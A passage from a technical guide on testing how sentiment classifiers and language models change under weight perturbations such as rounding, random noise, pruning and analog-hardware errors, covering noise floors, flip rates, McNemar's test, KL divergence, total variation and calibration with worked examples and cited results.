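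## Measuring the change: accuracy, flips, divergence and the noise floor

A robustness test runs a reference model and a perturbed model on the same texts and compares their labels. If anything besides the weights differs between the two runs, the tester cannot tell which difference caused a flip. A sound test therefore follows these steps in order:

1. Freeze the reference model. Save one particular fine-tuned copy together with its tokenizer.
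2. Fix the inputs and the software. Both models need the same texts, padding, batches and library versions, and the same number format for everything except the weights under test.
3. Measure the noise floor, which is the number of labels that flip when nominally the same model runs again after a restart, with another batch size or on another engine.
4. Score both models on the same texts, and store the logits for every text as well as the totals.
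5. Report the flip rate, the change in accuracy, the total variation and the calibration of both models, each with a confidence interval.

### Keeping everything but the weights the same

Identical weights and text can produce slightly different logits. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. The software chooses the order of the additions to suit the hardware and the batch, the group of texts it processes together.

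In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured how often such details change a label. They trained 180 text classifiers from scratch on five datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB. When they repeated a run with nothing changed, the logits were identical to the last bit. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped none of 226,104 labels. In a test with bf16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, the BERT classifiers flipped none of 192 labels, while GPT-2 classifiers that compute the probability of the whole text under each label flipped 2 of 192. The noise floor of an ordinary BERT classifier can therefore be zero, but the tester has to check that it is.

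Padding caused far more flips. Texts in a batch differ in length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. The BERT classifiers were padded on the right, and changing the padded length flipped none of their labels. The GPT-2 classifiers were padded on the left and counted positions from the start of the padded text, so extra filler moved every real word to a new position and flipped 20.1% of their labels. A tester who lets the padded length vary could easily mistake such flips for effects of the weight perturbation.

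The batch can affect results more with some 8-bit methods, which round the values passed between layers as well as the weights. If the software chooses the rounding scale from the whole batch, a text's label can depend on the other texts in the batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in generative models with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit models' choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Repeating the same arrangement changed none, so a rerun would not have revealed the problem.

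A low flip rate can also result from a broken model. Kasa and colleagues renumbered the positions in 15 fine-tuned GPT-2 classifiers without retraining them. Padding then flipped only one label in 29,463, but five of the classifiers had begun to give every text the same label. Testers should therefore check accuracy and how often the model predicts each label before treating a low flip rate as evidence of robustness.

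### The noise floor of two decision models

The programs that serve large models, called engines, add more variation. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this variation for Clef-flash and Clef, decision models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used the first 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks, which gave 2,400 decisions per model. One task was SST-5, in which the model sorts film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment.

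They restarted the server with identical settings, switched engines, raised the batch size from 1 to 8 and changed the kernel, the low-level routine that computes one type of layer. They also compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions with the 16-bit model in the same engine. The table shows how many of the 2,400 decisions flipped.

| Change | Flips, 9 billion parameters | Flips, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
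| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp engine | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM engine | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, 8-bit FP8, vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit NVFP4, vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Other engine, 16-bit (two comparisons) | 6 and 8 | 16 and 13 |
| Batch size 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Other kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit Q8_0, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit FP8, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
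| 16-bit to 4-bit NVFP4, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit versions flipped between 3.5% and 5.8% of decisions, far more than any change that kept the same number format. The 8-bit versions flipped between 0.9% and 2.1%. FP8 and NVFP4 also round the values passed between layers, so their flips do not all come from the weights.

The useful noise floor is the one for the engine and format under test. Q8_0 caused 21 and 25 flips in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model caused none, so those flips are a real effect of rounding. Restarting the NVFP4 models caused a similar number, 20 and 22, but those restarts involved a different engine and format, so they don't show that the Q8_0 flips are noise.

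A single restart may not be enough to measure the noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27-billion-parameter NVFP4 model three times. Two runs differed from each other on only 4 decisions, but each differed from the third on 22. They could not determine why. Compared with the original 16-bit model, the three runs had 137, 139 and 137 flips, so restarting changed which decisions flipped but barely changed the number of flips.

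A tester cannot correct for the noise floor by subtracting it from the flip count. FP8 flipped 51 of the smaller model's decisions relative to the 16-bit model in the same engine, but 47 relative to the 16-bit model in its original engine, even though changing the engine alone flipped 8. Some of the changes evidently cancelled, which is a good reason to run both models in one engine.

These figures come from two related models on one type of machine, and other setups may have much less or more noise. They also combine all 12 tasks, and the paper gives the change in accuracy for SST-5 separately, but not the number of flips.

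### Accuracy and flips on 872 sentences

Suppose that a reference model labels 811 of the 872 SST-2 validation sentences correctly, and that a comparison with its perturbed copy gives these counts:

| | Perturbed model right | Perturbed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 787 | 24 |
| Reference model wrong | 20 | 41 |

The perturbed model gets 807 sentences right, so accuracy falls from 93.0% to 92.5%, a loss of 0.46 percentage points. Yet 44 labels have flipped, 5.0% of the set, with 24 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The flip rate includes all 44, but the change in accuracy reflects only the net loss of four correct labels, because the other 40 flips cancel out.

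Real models show the same pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran their models on the full 31,275 questions. The Q4_K_M version of the larger model changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The model therefore got six fewer questions right, which lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced "label loyalty", the share of inputs that a compressed BERT classifier labels the same way as the original, which is one minus the flip rate. Rounding a BERT classifier to 8 bits after training lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%, but flipped about 10.4% of its labels, for a label loyalty of 89.6%.

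Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong when a generative model is compressed. They tested six rounding schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%. The two definitions are equivalent for two-label sentiment classification, where a wrong label can only change to the right one, but researchers who include a "neutral" label should state which definition they use.

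Dutta and colleagues also explain why gains and losses so often balance. There were usually fewer wrong answers than right ones, but, as with the reward models, the wrong ones changed more readily, often at about twice the rate.

### Did accuracy really fall?

The loss of four sentences in the SST-2 example could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the sentences on which one model is right and the other is wrong. If the two models are equally accurate in general, each such sentence is equally likely to favor either of them, like a coin toss. With *b* sentences going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is

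(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 20)² / 44 = 0.36.

This gives a p-value of about 0.55, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a difference at least this large about 55% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version of the test for compressed models, because the tester mainly wants to know whether the model got worse. Its p-value is the chance of at least 24 heads in 44 fair coin tosses, which is 0.33. Neither result is evidence of a loss. With 44 flips, the one-sided p-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 28 to 16, a loss of 1.4 points.

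A high p-value doesn't prove that accuracy held steady. In the example, the change in accuracy has a standard error of √44 / 872, or 0.76 points, so its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.0. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of sentences would raise the standard error to 1.24 points and make real losses harder to detect. To avoid this, the tester has to store the result for each text.

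Kübler and colleagues also give a formula for the power of the test. By this formula, if 5% of labels flip and the true drop in accuracy is 0.46 points, a tester needs about 15,000 examples for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. The SST-2 validation set is smaller than this, though the IMDB test set is large enough.

The flip rate needs an interval too. For 44 flips in 872 sentences, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.7%. Even if no labels flip, the true rate may be above zero. With a true flip rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in 872 independent sentences is (1 − p)⁸⁷², which equals 5% when *p* is 0.34%. The tester can therefore rule out only rates above 0.34% at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3,400 labels would change in a million reviews. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 sentences without a flip.

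All these intervals apply to one perturbed model and hold only if future texts resemble the test set. They don't include the variation between random draws of noise.

### Total variation and KL divergence

Counting flips does not measure how far the predicted probabilities moved. With two classes, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 in the predicted label's probability is not a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is. Total variation and KL divergence measure the size of the shift, whether or not the label changed.

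For one text, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. With two labels, this is just the change in the probability of either label. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the total variation is 0.05. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities that the reference and perturbed models give to label *i*. Here it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0051. The tester averages either measure over all the texts.

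The two measures grow at different rates. If the probability falls to 0.50 instead of 0.55, the total variation doubles to 0.10, but the KL divergence roughly quadruples, to 0.020. KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so perfect agreement is its minimum. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, and close to it the function grows with the square of the distance. For a two-label classifier whose margin shifts by a small amount Δm,

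total variation ≈ p(1 − p) |Δm|

KL ≈ p(1 − p) (Δm)² / 2,

where *p* is the probability of either label.

For small shifts in the margin, flips and total variation grow in proportion to the shift, while KL divergence grows with its square. Cutting KL divergence by three quarters should therefore only halve the number of flips. Felicio observed this pattern in Gemma models that their developer had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. After rounding, these models had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of ordinary models rounded the same way, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

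### From divergence to flips in 802 changed models

Felicio tested the relationship between these measures on 802 changed copies of 19 generative models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of change included several rounding and pruning methods, layer removal, random noise on the weights and rounding of the keys and values that the model stores for attention. Each copy and its original predicted the next token at every position in the same text, so an early disagreement could not alter the later inputs. A flip was a change in the most probable next token from the whole vocabulary, rather than a change in a sentiment label.

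The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.02 corresponded to a flip rate of about 2%, whichever method changed the model.

KL divergence had no such fixed relationship with flips. The number of flips for a given square root of KL varied fourfold between models and collections of text, mainly because reported KL values are already averaged over all positions when the square root is taken. Suppose 100 texts each have a KL divergence of 0.01. The average KL is 0.01, and the average square root is 0.1. If four texts instead have a divergence of 0.25 and the other 96 have zero, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.02. The number of flips is roughly proportional to the average square root, so the first case should produce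 about five times as many.

This matters when comparing figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of changed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two were made from different models and tested on different texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When both were changed copies of one model tested on the same texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs.

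Felicio also proves a bound that holds for every kind of change. Let δ be the gap between the reference model's two highest probabilities for a text. The label can flip only if the total variation for that text is at least δ/2, because the old label's loss and the new label's gain in probability must add up to at least δ, and neither can exceed the total variation. For a sentence with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the gap is 0.20, so the label cannot flip unless at least 0.10 of probability moves. Kasa and colleagues prove the same condition for text classifiers.

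Over a whole test set, the bound becomes

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × (average total variation) / h,

where *F(h)* is the share of texts with a gap below *h*, and the tester may choose any positive *h*. If 5% of texts have a gap below 0.5 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 5% + 4% = 9% of labels can flip. The near-one ratio would suggest about 1%. In Felicio's measurements, flip rates were typically about 16% of the best available bound, so the bound is safe but loose, and it doesn't explain why the ratio is near one.

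According to Felicio, the ratio arises because these methods disturb the logits much as random noise does. If two options compete and margins are spread evenly near zero, a small random shift produces equal amounts of flips and total variation. Real models depart from this case in ways that largely offset each other. Larger margins are less common, which raises the ratio, and options outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it.

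The ratio had a median of about 1.2 on ordinary prose, but this did not hold everywhere. Felicio then registered predictions for three more models before testing them. On computer code, the median for Mistral-Nemo fell to 0.91, outside the predicted range, and the 8-bit version of that model had a ratio of 0.85. The noise account explained the removal of whole layers less well than other changes, and Felicio warns against assuming that the result applies to fine-tuning.

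The ratio of label flips to total variation may also differ from one in a sentiment classifier. If a perturbation halves every logit, no label flips, but the probability for the Hugging Face sentence drops from 0.96 to 0.83, a total variation of 0.13. Even with random shifts, the ratio is probably below one for a classifier with few margins near zero and many at 3 or 4, because shifts at the larger margins add to total variation but flip hardly any labels. When both models are available, the tester should count the flips directly.

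Total variation is still worth reporting, because many applications use the probabilities themselves. A company might send a review to a person unless the classifier gives its label a probability of at least 90%. When Kasa and colleagues switched their classifiers from 32-bit numbers to bf16, about 1.0% of labels changed, but 3.1% of decisions that depended on a probability threshold changed.

### Calibration

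A perturbation can also make the model's probabilities less trustworthy. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups the predictions by the probability of the chosen label, finds the absolute difference between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. For example, suppose 700 sentences have an average probability of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.96, and the other 172 have an average probability of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75. The expected calibration error is (700 × 0.02 + 172 × 0.05) / 872 = 0.026.

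A low calibration error doesn't mean the classifier is good. A classifier that answered "positive" to every SST-2 validation sentence with a probability of 0.509 would have an error of almost zero, because 50.9% of the sentences are positive. Calibration error also doesn't measure whether two models agree. In the noise-floor study, the NVFP4 version of the 27-billion-parameter model lost 0.65 points of accuracy and changed 4.8% of the 31,275 decisions, yet its calibration error improved from 0.0252 to 0.0235. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, worsened from 0.234 to 0.244.

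Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the predictions, and it is imprecise on a small test set. In the SST-2 example the reference model makes only 61 mistakes, so a few sentences can noticeably change the result. A tester can estimate an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 872 sentences at random with replacement and recalculating the measure, a few thousand times over. The same method gives intervals for total variation and KL divergence. Each draw should include both models' results for the same sentences to keep the comparison paired.

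### Whether the flips were improvements

None of the measures of disagreement shows whether the perturbed model is better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two questions with a simple identity. If *v* answers change between right and wrong on a test of *N* items, and a fraction *f* of those changes are improvements, then

change in accuracy = v(2f − 1) / N.

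In the SST-2 example, *v* is 44 and *f* is 20/44, which gives the loss of 0.46 points. The flip count gives *v* but not *f*.

KL divergence has the same limitation. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 rounded versions of one generative model on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Across all 28, versions with higher KL divergence tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL divergence had zero correlation with the score, although it was still closely correlated with the number of changed answers (0.94). KL divergence could identify badly damaged versions, but it could not rank the good ones that a developer would choose between.

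Flip rates can mislead in the same way. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter generative model on 25,282 benchmark questions. An 8-bit version changed 8.7% of the scores between right and wrong and gained 0.04 points of accuracy. Another version, which kept the original weights but stored attention keys and values in 8 bits, changed 9.0% of the scores and lost 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002). The two versions would have looked almost identical under a limit on flips. Rerunning the original model, or moving it to another engine or other hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores. This noise floor is higher than in the classifier studies, probably because the model wrote out many of its answers, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

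McNemar's test cannot replace the flip count. If a model makes 436 new mistakes and gets 430 new cases right, the test finds no significant difference in accuracy, even though customers receive different answers in 866 cases.

The tester needs correct labels to tell which flips are improvements and which are mistakes, but a company's own reviews often lack them. In a two-class task, people only need to label the texts that flipped, because the others add equally to both models' accuracy. At a flip rate of 5%, they would read about 50 of every thousand reviews, ideally without knowing which model gave which label.

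## Testing with random noise and deleted weights

Random noise is the easiest weight perturbation to test. The tester adds random errors to the weights, counts how many predicted labels change, and repeats this with larger errors until the classifier fails. The results roughly predict how the classifier would perform on analog chips, which store weights imprecisely, and give a baseline for judging other weight perturbations.

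### Running the test

To give every layer noise of the same relative size, the tester replaces each weight *w* with

w′ = w + r × RMS × z,

where RMS is the root mean square of the layer's weights, *r* is the relative noise size and *z* is a new draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. The multiplicative version is w′ = w(1 + rz). Both versions produce the same total amount of error in a layer but distribute it differently among the weights, so a tester with no particular hardware in mind can run both.

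Random deletion sets each weight to zero with probability *p*. The typical error in a weight is then √*p* times the typical weight, so deleting 5% of the weights causes an error of 22% of the typical weight, and deleting 45% causes an error of 67%.

The next choice is which layers to perturb. Adding noise to all the attention and feed-forward matrices tests the whole network, while adding it to one layer at a time shows which layers are sensitive. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, took the second approach with a model that names objects in pictures. They combined 40 layers with ten noise levels, ten shares of affected units and 50 random seeds, each producing different noise. To check that 50 seeds were enough, they compared the results from odd- and even-numbered seeds and found a correlation above 0.998. A tester can do the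 same with a sentiment classifier by comparing how often each sentence's predicted label changes in the two halves of the seeds.

With few seeds, the tester may miss rare bad draws. If none of 20 draws exceeds the acceptable flip rate, then at 95% confidence, up to 14% of all possible draws could still exceed it. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 draws without a failure. This matters for hardware because each draw represents one chip.

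Two mistakes are easy to make. The first is adding new noise to an already perturbed copy instead of reloading the original weights. The noise then accumulates, and after 20 draws it is about 4.5 times too large. The second is storing the weights in a 16-bit format, where rounding can erase very small noise.

For each noise size, the tester then plots accuracy, the flip rate and the share of texts that receive each label, with a separate point for every draw.

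### Noise in a GPT-2 sentiment classifier

Daras and colleagues published results of this kind for SST-2 and four other GLUE tasks in 2022. They used the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for newer or larger models. They trained it further on English Wikipedia, fine-tuned a copy for each task, and added noise of the same absolute size to all the attention weights.

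The table shows the average accuracy of these English-only models. The second column gives the noise divided by the typical attention weight, estimated earlier at 0.17.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Relative to typical weight | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 82.8% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 90.7% | 87.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.03 | 17% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 77.6% |
| 0.04 | 23% | 87.8% | 84.9% | 49.4% |
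| 0.05 | 29% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| 0.06 | 35% | 67.7% | 65.3% | 31.6% |
| 0.07 | 40% | 54.5% | 63.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.09 | 52% | 51.6% | 63.1% | 31.6% |
| *Always one label* | | *50.9% or 49.1%* | *63% ("no")* | *32% ("no")* |

SST-2 accuracy hardly changes with noise up to 0.02, then drops steeply. Noise of 0.03 lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, while doubling the noise to 0.06 lowers it by 23.1 points, 33 times as much. This sudden drop suggests that errors in different layers compound, an effect the linear account leaves out.

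Daras and colleagues reported accuracy but not how many labels flipped, so labels may have changed even where the curve is flat. With accuracies of 90.8% and 90.7%, anywhere from 0.1% to 18.5% of the labels could have flipped. The upper figure would require the noise to correct every mistake the original model made, so the true rate is probably much lower.

Deleting weights reduced accuracy less than adding noise of a similar size. When a quarter of the attention weights were deleted, an error of 50% of the typical weight, SST-2 accuracy was still 80.6%. Noise of 0.09, an error of 52%, reduced it to 51.6%. This is possibly because training makes some weights small where the inputs are large, so deleting those weights has little effect but adding noise to them has a large one.

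### Recognizing collapse to one label

At the highest noise level, all three accuracies are close to the score for always giving one label. On SST-2, random guessing would also score about 50%, so accuracy can't show whether the network is repeating one label or guessing. QQP and MRPC are unbalanced, and their accuracies match the shares of pairs whose correct answer is "no", as they did after heavy deletion, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing. The MRPC average was also exactly 31.6% at every noise level from 0.06 upward. It would have been higher if even a few draws of noise had made the network output "yes" for every pair, so almost every draw probably made it output "no" for almost every pair.

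Strong noise in the attention layers probably obscures the differences between texts, so the output layer receives nearly the same vector for every text and computes nearly the same logits.

The SST-2 figure of 67.7% is an average over draws. Every draw could have scored about 68%, or 44% of them could have still scored 90% while the rest fell to 50%. Plotting each draw separately would distinguish these cases.

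The most direct check for collapse is to count how often each perturbed model gives each label. An accurate model labels about half of the SST-2 validation sentences positive. If the share rises to 70%, the model is already favoring one label, and a share near 0% or 100% means it has collapsed and gives nearly every sentence the same label.

### The bilingual model

The experiment mainly tested whether training on two languages makes a network more robust. Daras and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 on English and Greek text, with the same total amount of data, and fine-tuned it on the same tasks. The bilingual model began with lower accuracy on SST-2 but withstood random deletion of weights much better.

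| Attention weights deleted | English-only, SST-2 | Bilingual, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 15% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| 20% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| 45% | 65.1% | 77.3% |

Under additive noise, the bilingual model had no clear advantage on SST-2. The English-only model was ahead up to noise of 0.06 (67.7% against 63.9%). The bilingual model led by two or three points at 0.07 and 0.08, where both models were close to 50%.

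On MRPC with noise of 0.05, the bilingual model scored 67.3% and the other model scored 32.6%. Always answering "yes" and always answering "no" would give similar scores, so much of the gap could come from the two networks collapsing to different answers rather than from the bilingual model being more robust.

Daras and colleagues attribute the bilingual advantage to regularization, meaning pressure toward smaller weights. In their linear model, several tasks share one set of features, and each task has its own output weights. Noise of variance *s*² in the shared features adds an error of *s*² times the average squared length of the output weights. When the tasks are very different, the shared features can only partly fit each one, so the best output weights are shorter. In their example with a single shared feature, the squared length is 1/2 for two unrelated tasks and 1/3 for three. Adding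 the third task worsens the fit when there is no noise but reduces the error that noise adds.

The evidence from GPT-2 supports this argument only loosely, because it comes from the attention weights that received the noise, whereas the argument is about the output weights that follow them. The squared weights of one attention layer sum to 60,663 in the bilingual SST-2 model and 70,568 in the English-only one. The same absolute noise is therefore about 8% larger relative to the bilingual model's weights, which may be one reason its advantage appears under deletion but not under noise.

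While preparing the final version of the paper, Daras and colleagues discovered that they had cut the bilingual model's training texts at 128 tokens and the English-only model's at 1,024. They retrained the bilingual model with the longer limit and again found it more robust, but they tested only its text prediction with randomly deleted weights, not its classification. The SST-2 difference could therefore still be due partly to text length.

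### Noise in analog in-memory hardware

An ordinary chip keeps moving weights from memory to a processor, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analog in-memory hardware computes inside the memory instead. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, or as the difference between the conductances of two cells if the weight can be negative. The chip applies a voltage for each input, and the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up along a column of cells, so each column computes a weighted sum in one step. A converter then turns the sum into a digital number.

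Only layers with fixed weights run on analog arrays. The products of queries and keys, the softmax and the normalization steps remain digital. In *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training*, Lammie, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulated RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, with 85.6 million of its 124.6 million parameters on analog arrays.

Spoon, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, describe three sources of error in phase-change memory, a common type of analog cell:

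- Programming noise is the difference between the conductance the chip tries to set and the one it achieves. It stays the same until someone reprograms the cell.
- Read noise is a fluctuation between one reading of a cell and the next.
- Drift is a gradual loss of conductance after programming.

Drift follows a power law, in which conductance is proportional to *t*^−ν at time *t*. In the model that Spoon and colleagues use, the average ν is between 0.049 and 0.1, depending on the cell's target conductance. Between one hour and one month after programming, a typical cell therefore loses about 28% to 48% of its conductance. The chip can correct for the average loss by scaling its outputs, but this does not correct the differences between cells. Even the smallest spread of ν in the model, a standard deviation of 0.008, leaves relative errors of about 5% after a month.

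A simulation should keep programming errors and drift rates fixed for each chip but draw new read noise for each computation. Because of read noise, the same chip can give the same review different labels on two runs, and this variation sets the chip's noise floor.

The largest weight in an array determines how much a given conductance error changes the weights. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), a study of image classifiers, maps each layer's weights onto the full conductance range and scales the noise to match. If a maximum conductance of 25 microsiemens represents a weight of 0.2, an error of 1 microsiemens changes a weight by 0.008. If the array also holds one weight of 1.0, the same error changes any weight in it by 0.04.

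In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated such errors on a chip with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, the average benchmark accuracy of the generative model Phi-4 had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%. They then mixed the rows and columns of each matrix so that no cell had to hold an unusually large weight, subtracted the average input, and reversed both changes digitally. These steps left the underlying calculation unchanged but raised accuracy to 72.2% without retraining. Part of the improvement came from smaller converter errors, so the weight errors alone don't account for the loss.

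### Sentiment classifiers with analog noise

Fine-tuned sentiment classifiers have lost much less accuracy in simulations. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) added analog noise to ordinary classifiers without retraining them. On SST-2, averaged over three seeds, BERT lost about one point, RoBERTa two and ALBERT three. The simulation included weight noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum conductance, plus read noise, drift and output errors.

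Lammie and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy for RoBERTa, although they had fine-tuned it with added noise to prepare it for the hardware. The model scored 93.5% on SST-2 without simulated hardware errors. One hour after simulated programming, it scored about 88% to 90% in most configurations, averaged over ten repetitions. Their simulation included wire resistance and converters that can saturate, which may explain some of the difference from Rahman and Qian's result.

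In *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated a design in which BERT-base lost no accuracy on SST-2 and gained 0.12 points, or one sentence out of 872. But this design stores the weights in cells with only a few widely spaced levels, so its circuits can recover the exact values despite small fluctuations. The result is mainly evidence that the circuits remove the noise, and gives little information about how much noise BERT can tolerate.

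| Simulation | Classifier | Noise | SST-2, digital | SST-2, analog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Qian | BERT-base | 5% of maximum conductance, plus other errors | 93% | 92% |
| Rahman and Qian | ALBERT | same | 93% | 90% |
| Rahman and Qian | RoBERTa-base | same | 94% | 92% |
| Lammie and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, trained with noise | model fitted to measurements of a million cells | 93.5% | about 88–90% |
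| Wang and colleagues | BERT-base | under 5% of the signal | 93.00% | 93.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT-large | same | 92.43% | 92.78% |

None of these studies reports flips, but Rahman and Qian give the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. DeBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 91% to 89%, but its loss almost tripled, from 0.48 to 1.40. The predicted probabilities had become much less reliable than one would expect from the drop in accuracy.

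Rahman and Qian also added noise to one type of matrix at a time. Noise in the query, key and value matrices reduced accuracy the most, while noise in the feed-forward matrices reduced it relatively little. On a question-answering task, the drop in performance grew with the length of the text and exceeded five points for the longest inputs. Long reviews, such as those in IMDB, might therefore be more vulnerable than the short sentences in SST-2, but the SST-2 results can't confirm this.

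Spoon and colleagues simulated BERT-base, fine-tuned with noise, on eight GLUE tasks, repeating the simulation 25 times for each time point. One month after programming, several tasks matched the digital baseline, and the largest drop was about 4%, on MNLI. The average score was 1.29% below the baseline, and halving the programming and read noise reduced this gap to 0.6%. They used the best of five trained models for each task, so an arbitrary fine-tuned copy might do worse.

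In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, ALBERT's average accuracy on seven GLUE tasks was 1.8% lower on a real chip than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve of its layers, so the whole network needed only 7.1 million weights. But one badly programmed cell therefore causes the same error twelve times, which may be why ALBERT lost the most accuracy on SST-2 in Rahman and Qian's simulation.

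### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Noise can harm generative models more because one wrong token affects the tokens that follow. An autoregressive model generates tokens from left to right and never revises them. A diffusion language model starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over many rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence.

Feng and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion language models on a cluster of 16 analog chips, which computed the attention and feed-forward multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. With noise of about 15% of each weight, the autoregressive model Llama-3-8B fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. These two models differ in their training data and received different numbers of worked examples in their prompts,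 but smaller models matched in size and training showed the same pattern. In the models with 125 million parameters, prediction loss rose by 0.75% for the autoregressive model and 0.19% for the diffusion model.

Feng and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds help by averaging out the noise. They drew new weight errors for every round of a simulated run, which should have made averaging more effective, but this gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same errors. The timing of decisions mattered more. When they forced the 125-million-parameter model to fix a token in the first round, 85% of the later tokens no longer matched. Forcing the same decision eight rounds later reduced this to 30%. Using more rounds also helped LLaDA. Going from 64 to 512 rounds cut its relative loss of accuracy from 40.4% to 3.9%, but each answer took almost eight times as long.

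This advantage probably doesn't extend to a BERT sentiment classifier or a prompted model that answers with one word, because each makes a single decision and has no earlier output to build on. If a prompted model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, early errors could spread as Feng and colleagues describe.

### Comparing noise levels between papers

The same number can describe very different amounts of noise, so the table converts several published levels to a fraction of the typical weight. The figure for Rahman and Qian assumes that the largest weight in each group that shares a scale is three times the typical weight.

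| Source | Stated noise | Measured against | Weights affected | Share of typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daras and colleagues | 0.05 | nothing (absolute) | attention | 29% |
| Rahman and Qian | 0.05 | maximum conductance | attention and feed-forward | about 15% |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.15 | each weight | attention and feed-forward | 15% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.1 to 2.0 | each weight | some units in one layer | 110% to 200% |

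After this conversion, two of the sentiment results look consistent. Rahman and Qian's BERT lost about one point with noise of roughly 15%, and the GPT-2 classifier lost 0.7 points with noise of 17%. But the agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the GPT-2 test did not perturb the feed-forward layers or include read noise or drift.

Noise of the same relative size can have very different effects. At about 15% noise, a BERT sentiment classifier lost one point of accuracy, while Llama-3-8B lost almost a third of its score on mathematics problems. The effect depends on the task, the model, the affected layers, and any noise training or corrections for drift. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) also reports that unmodified generative models perform worse on analog hardware than digital models with 4-bit weights, so the small losses on SST-2 cannot be assumed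 to hold for harder tasks.

To make a noise test comparable with others, testers should report the noise formula, the layers it applies to, and the total error in each layer as a share of that layer's weights. They should also report the number of random draws and whether each draw stayed fixed across texts.

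## Testing with rounded weights and removed layers

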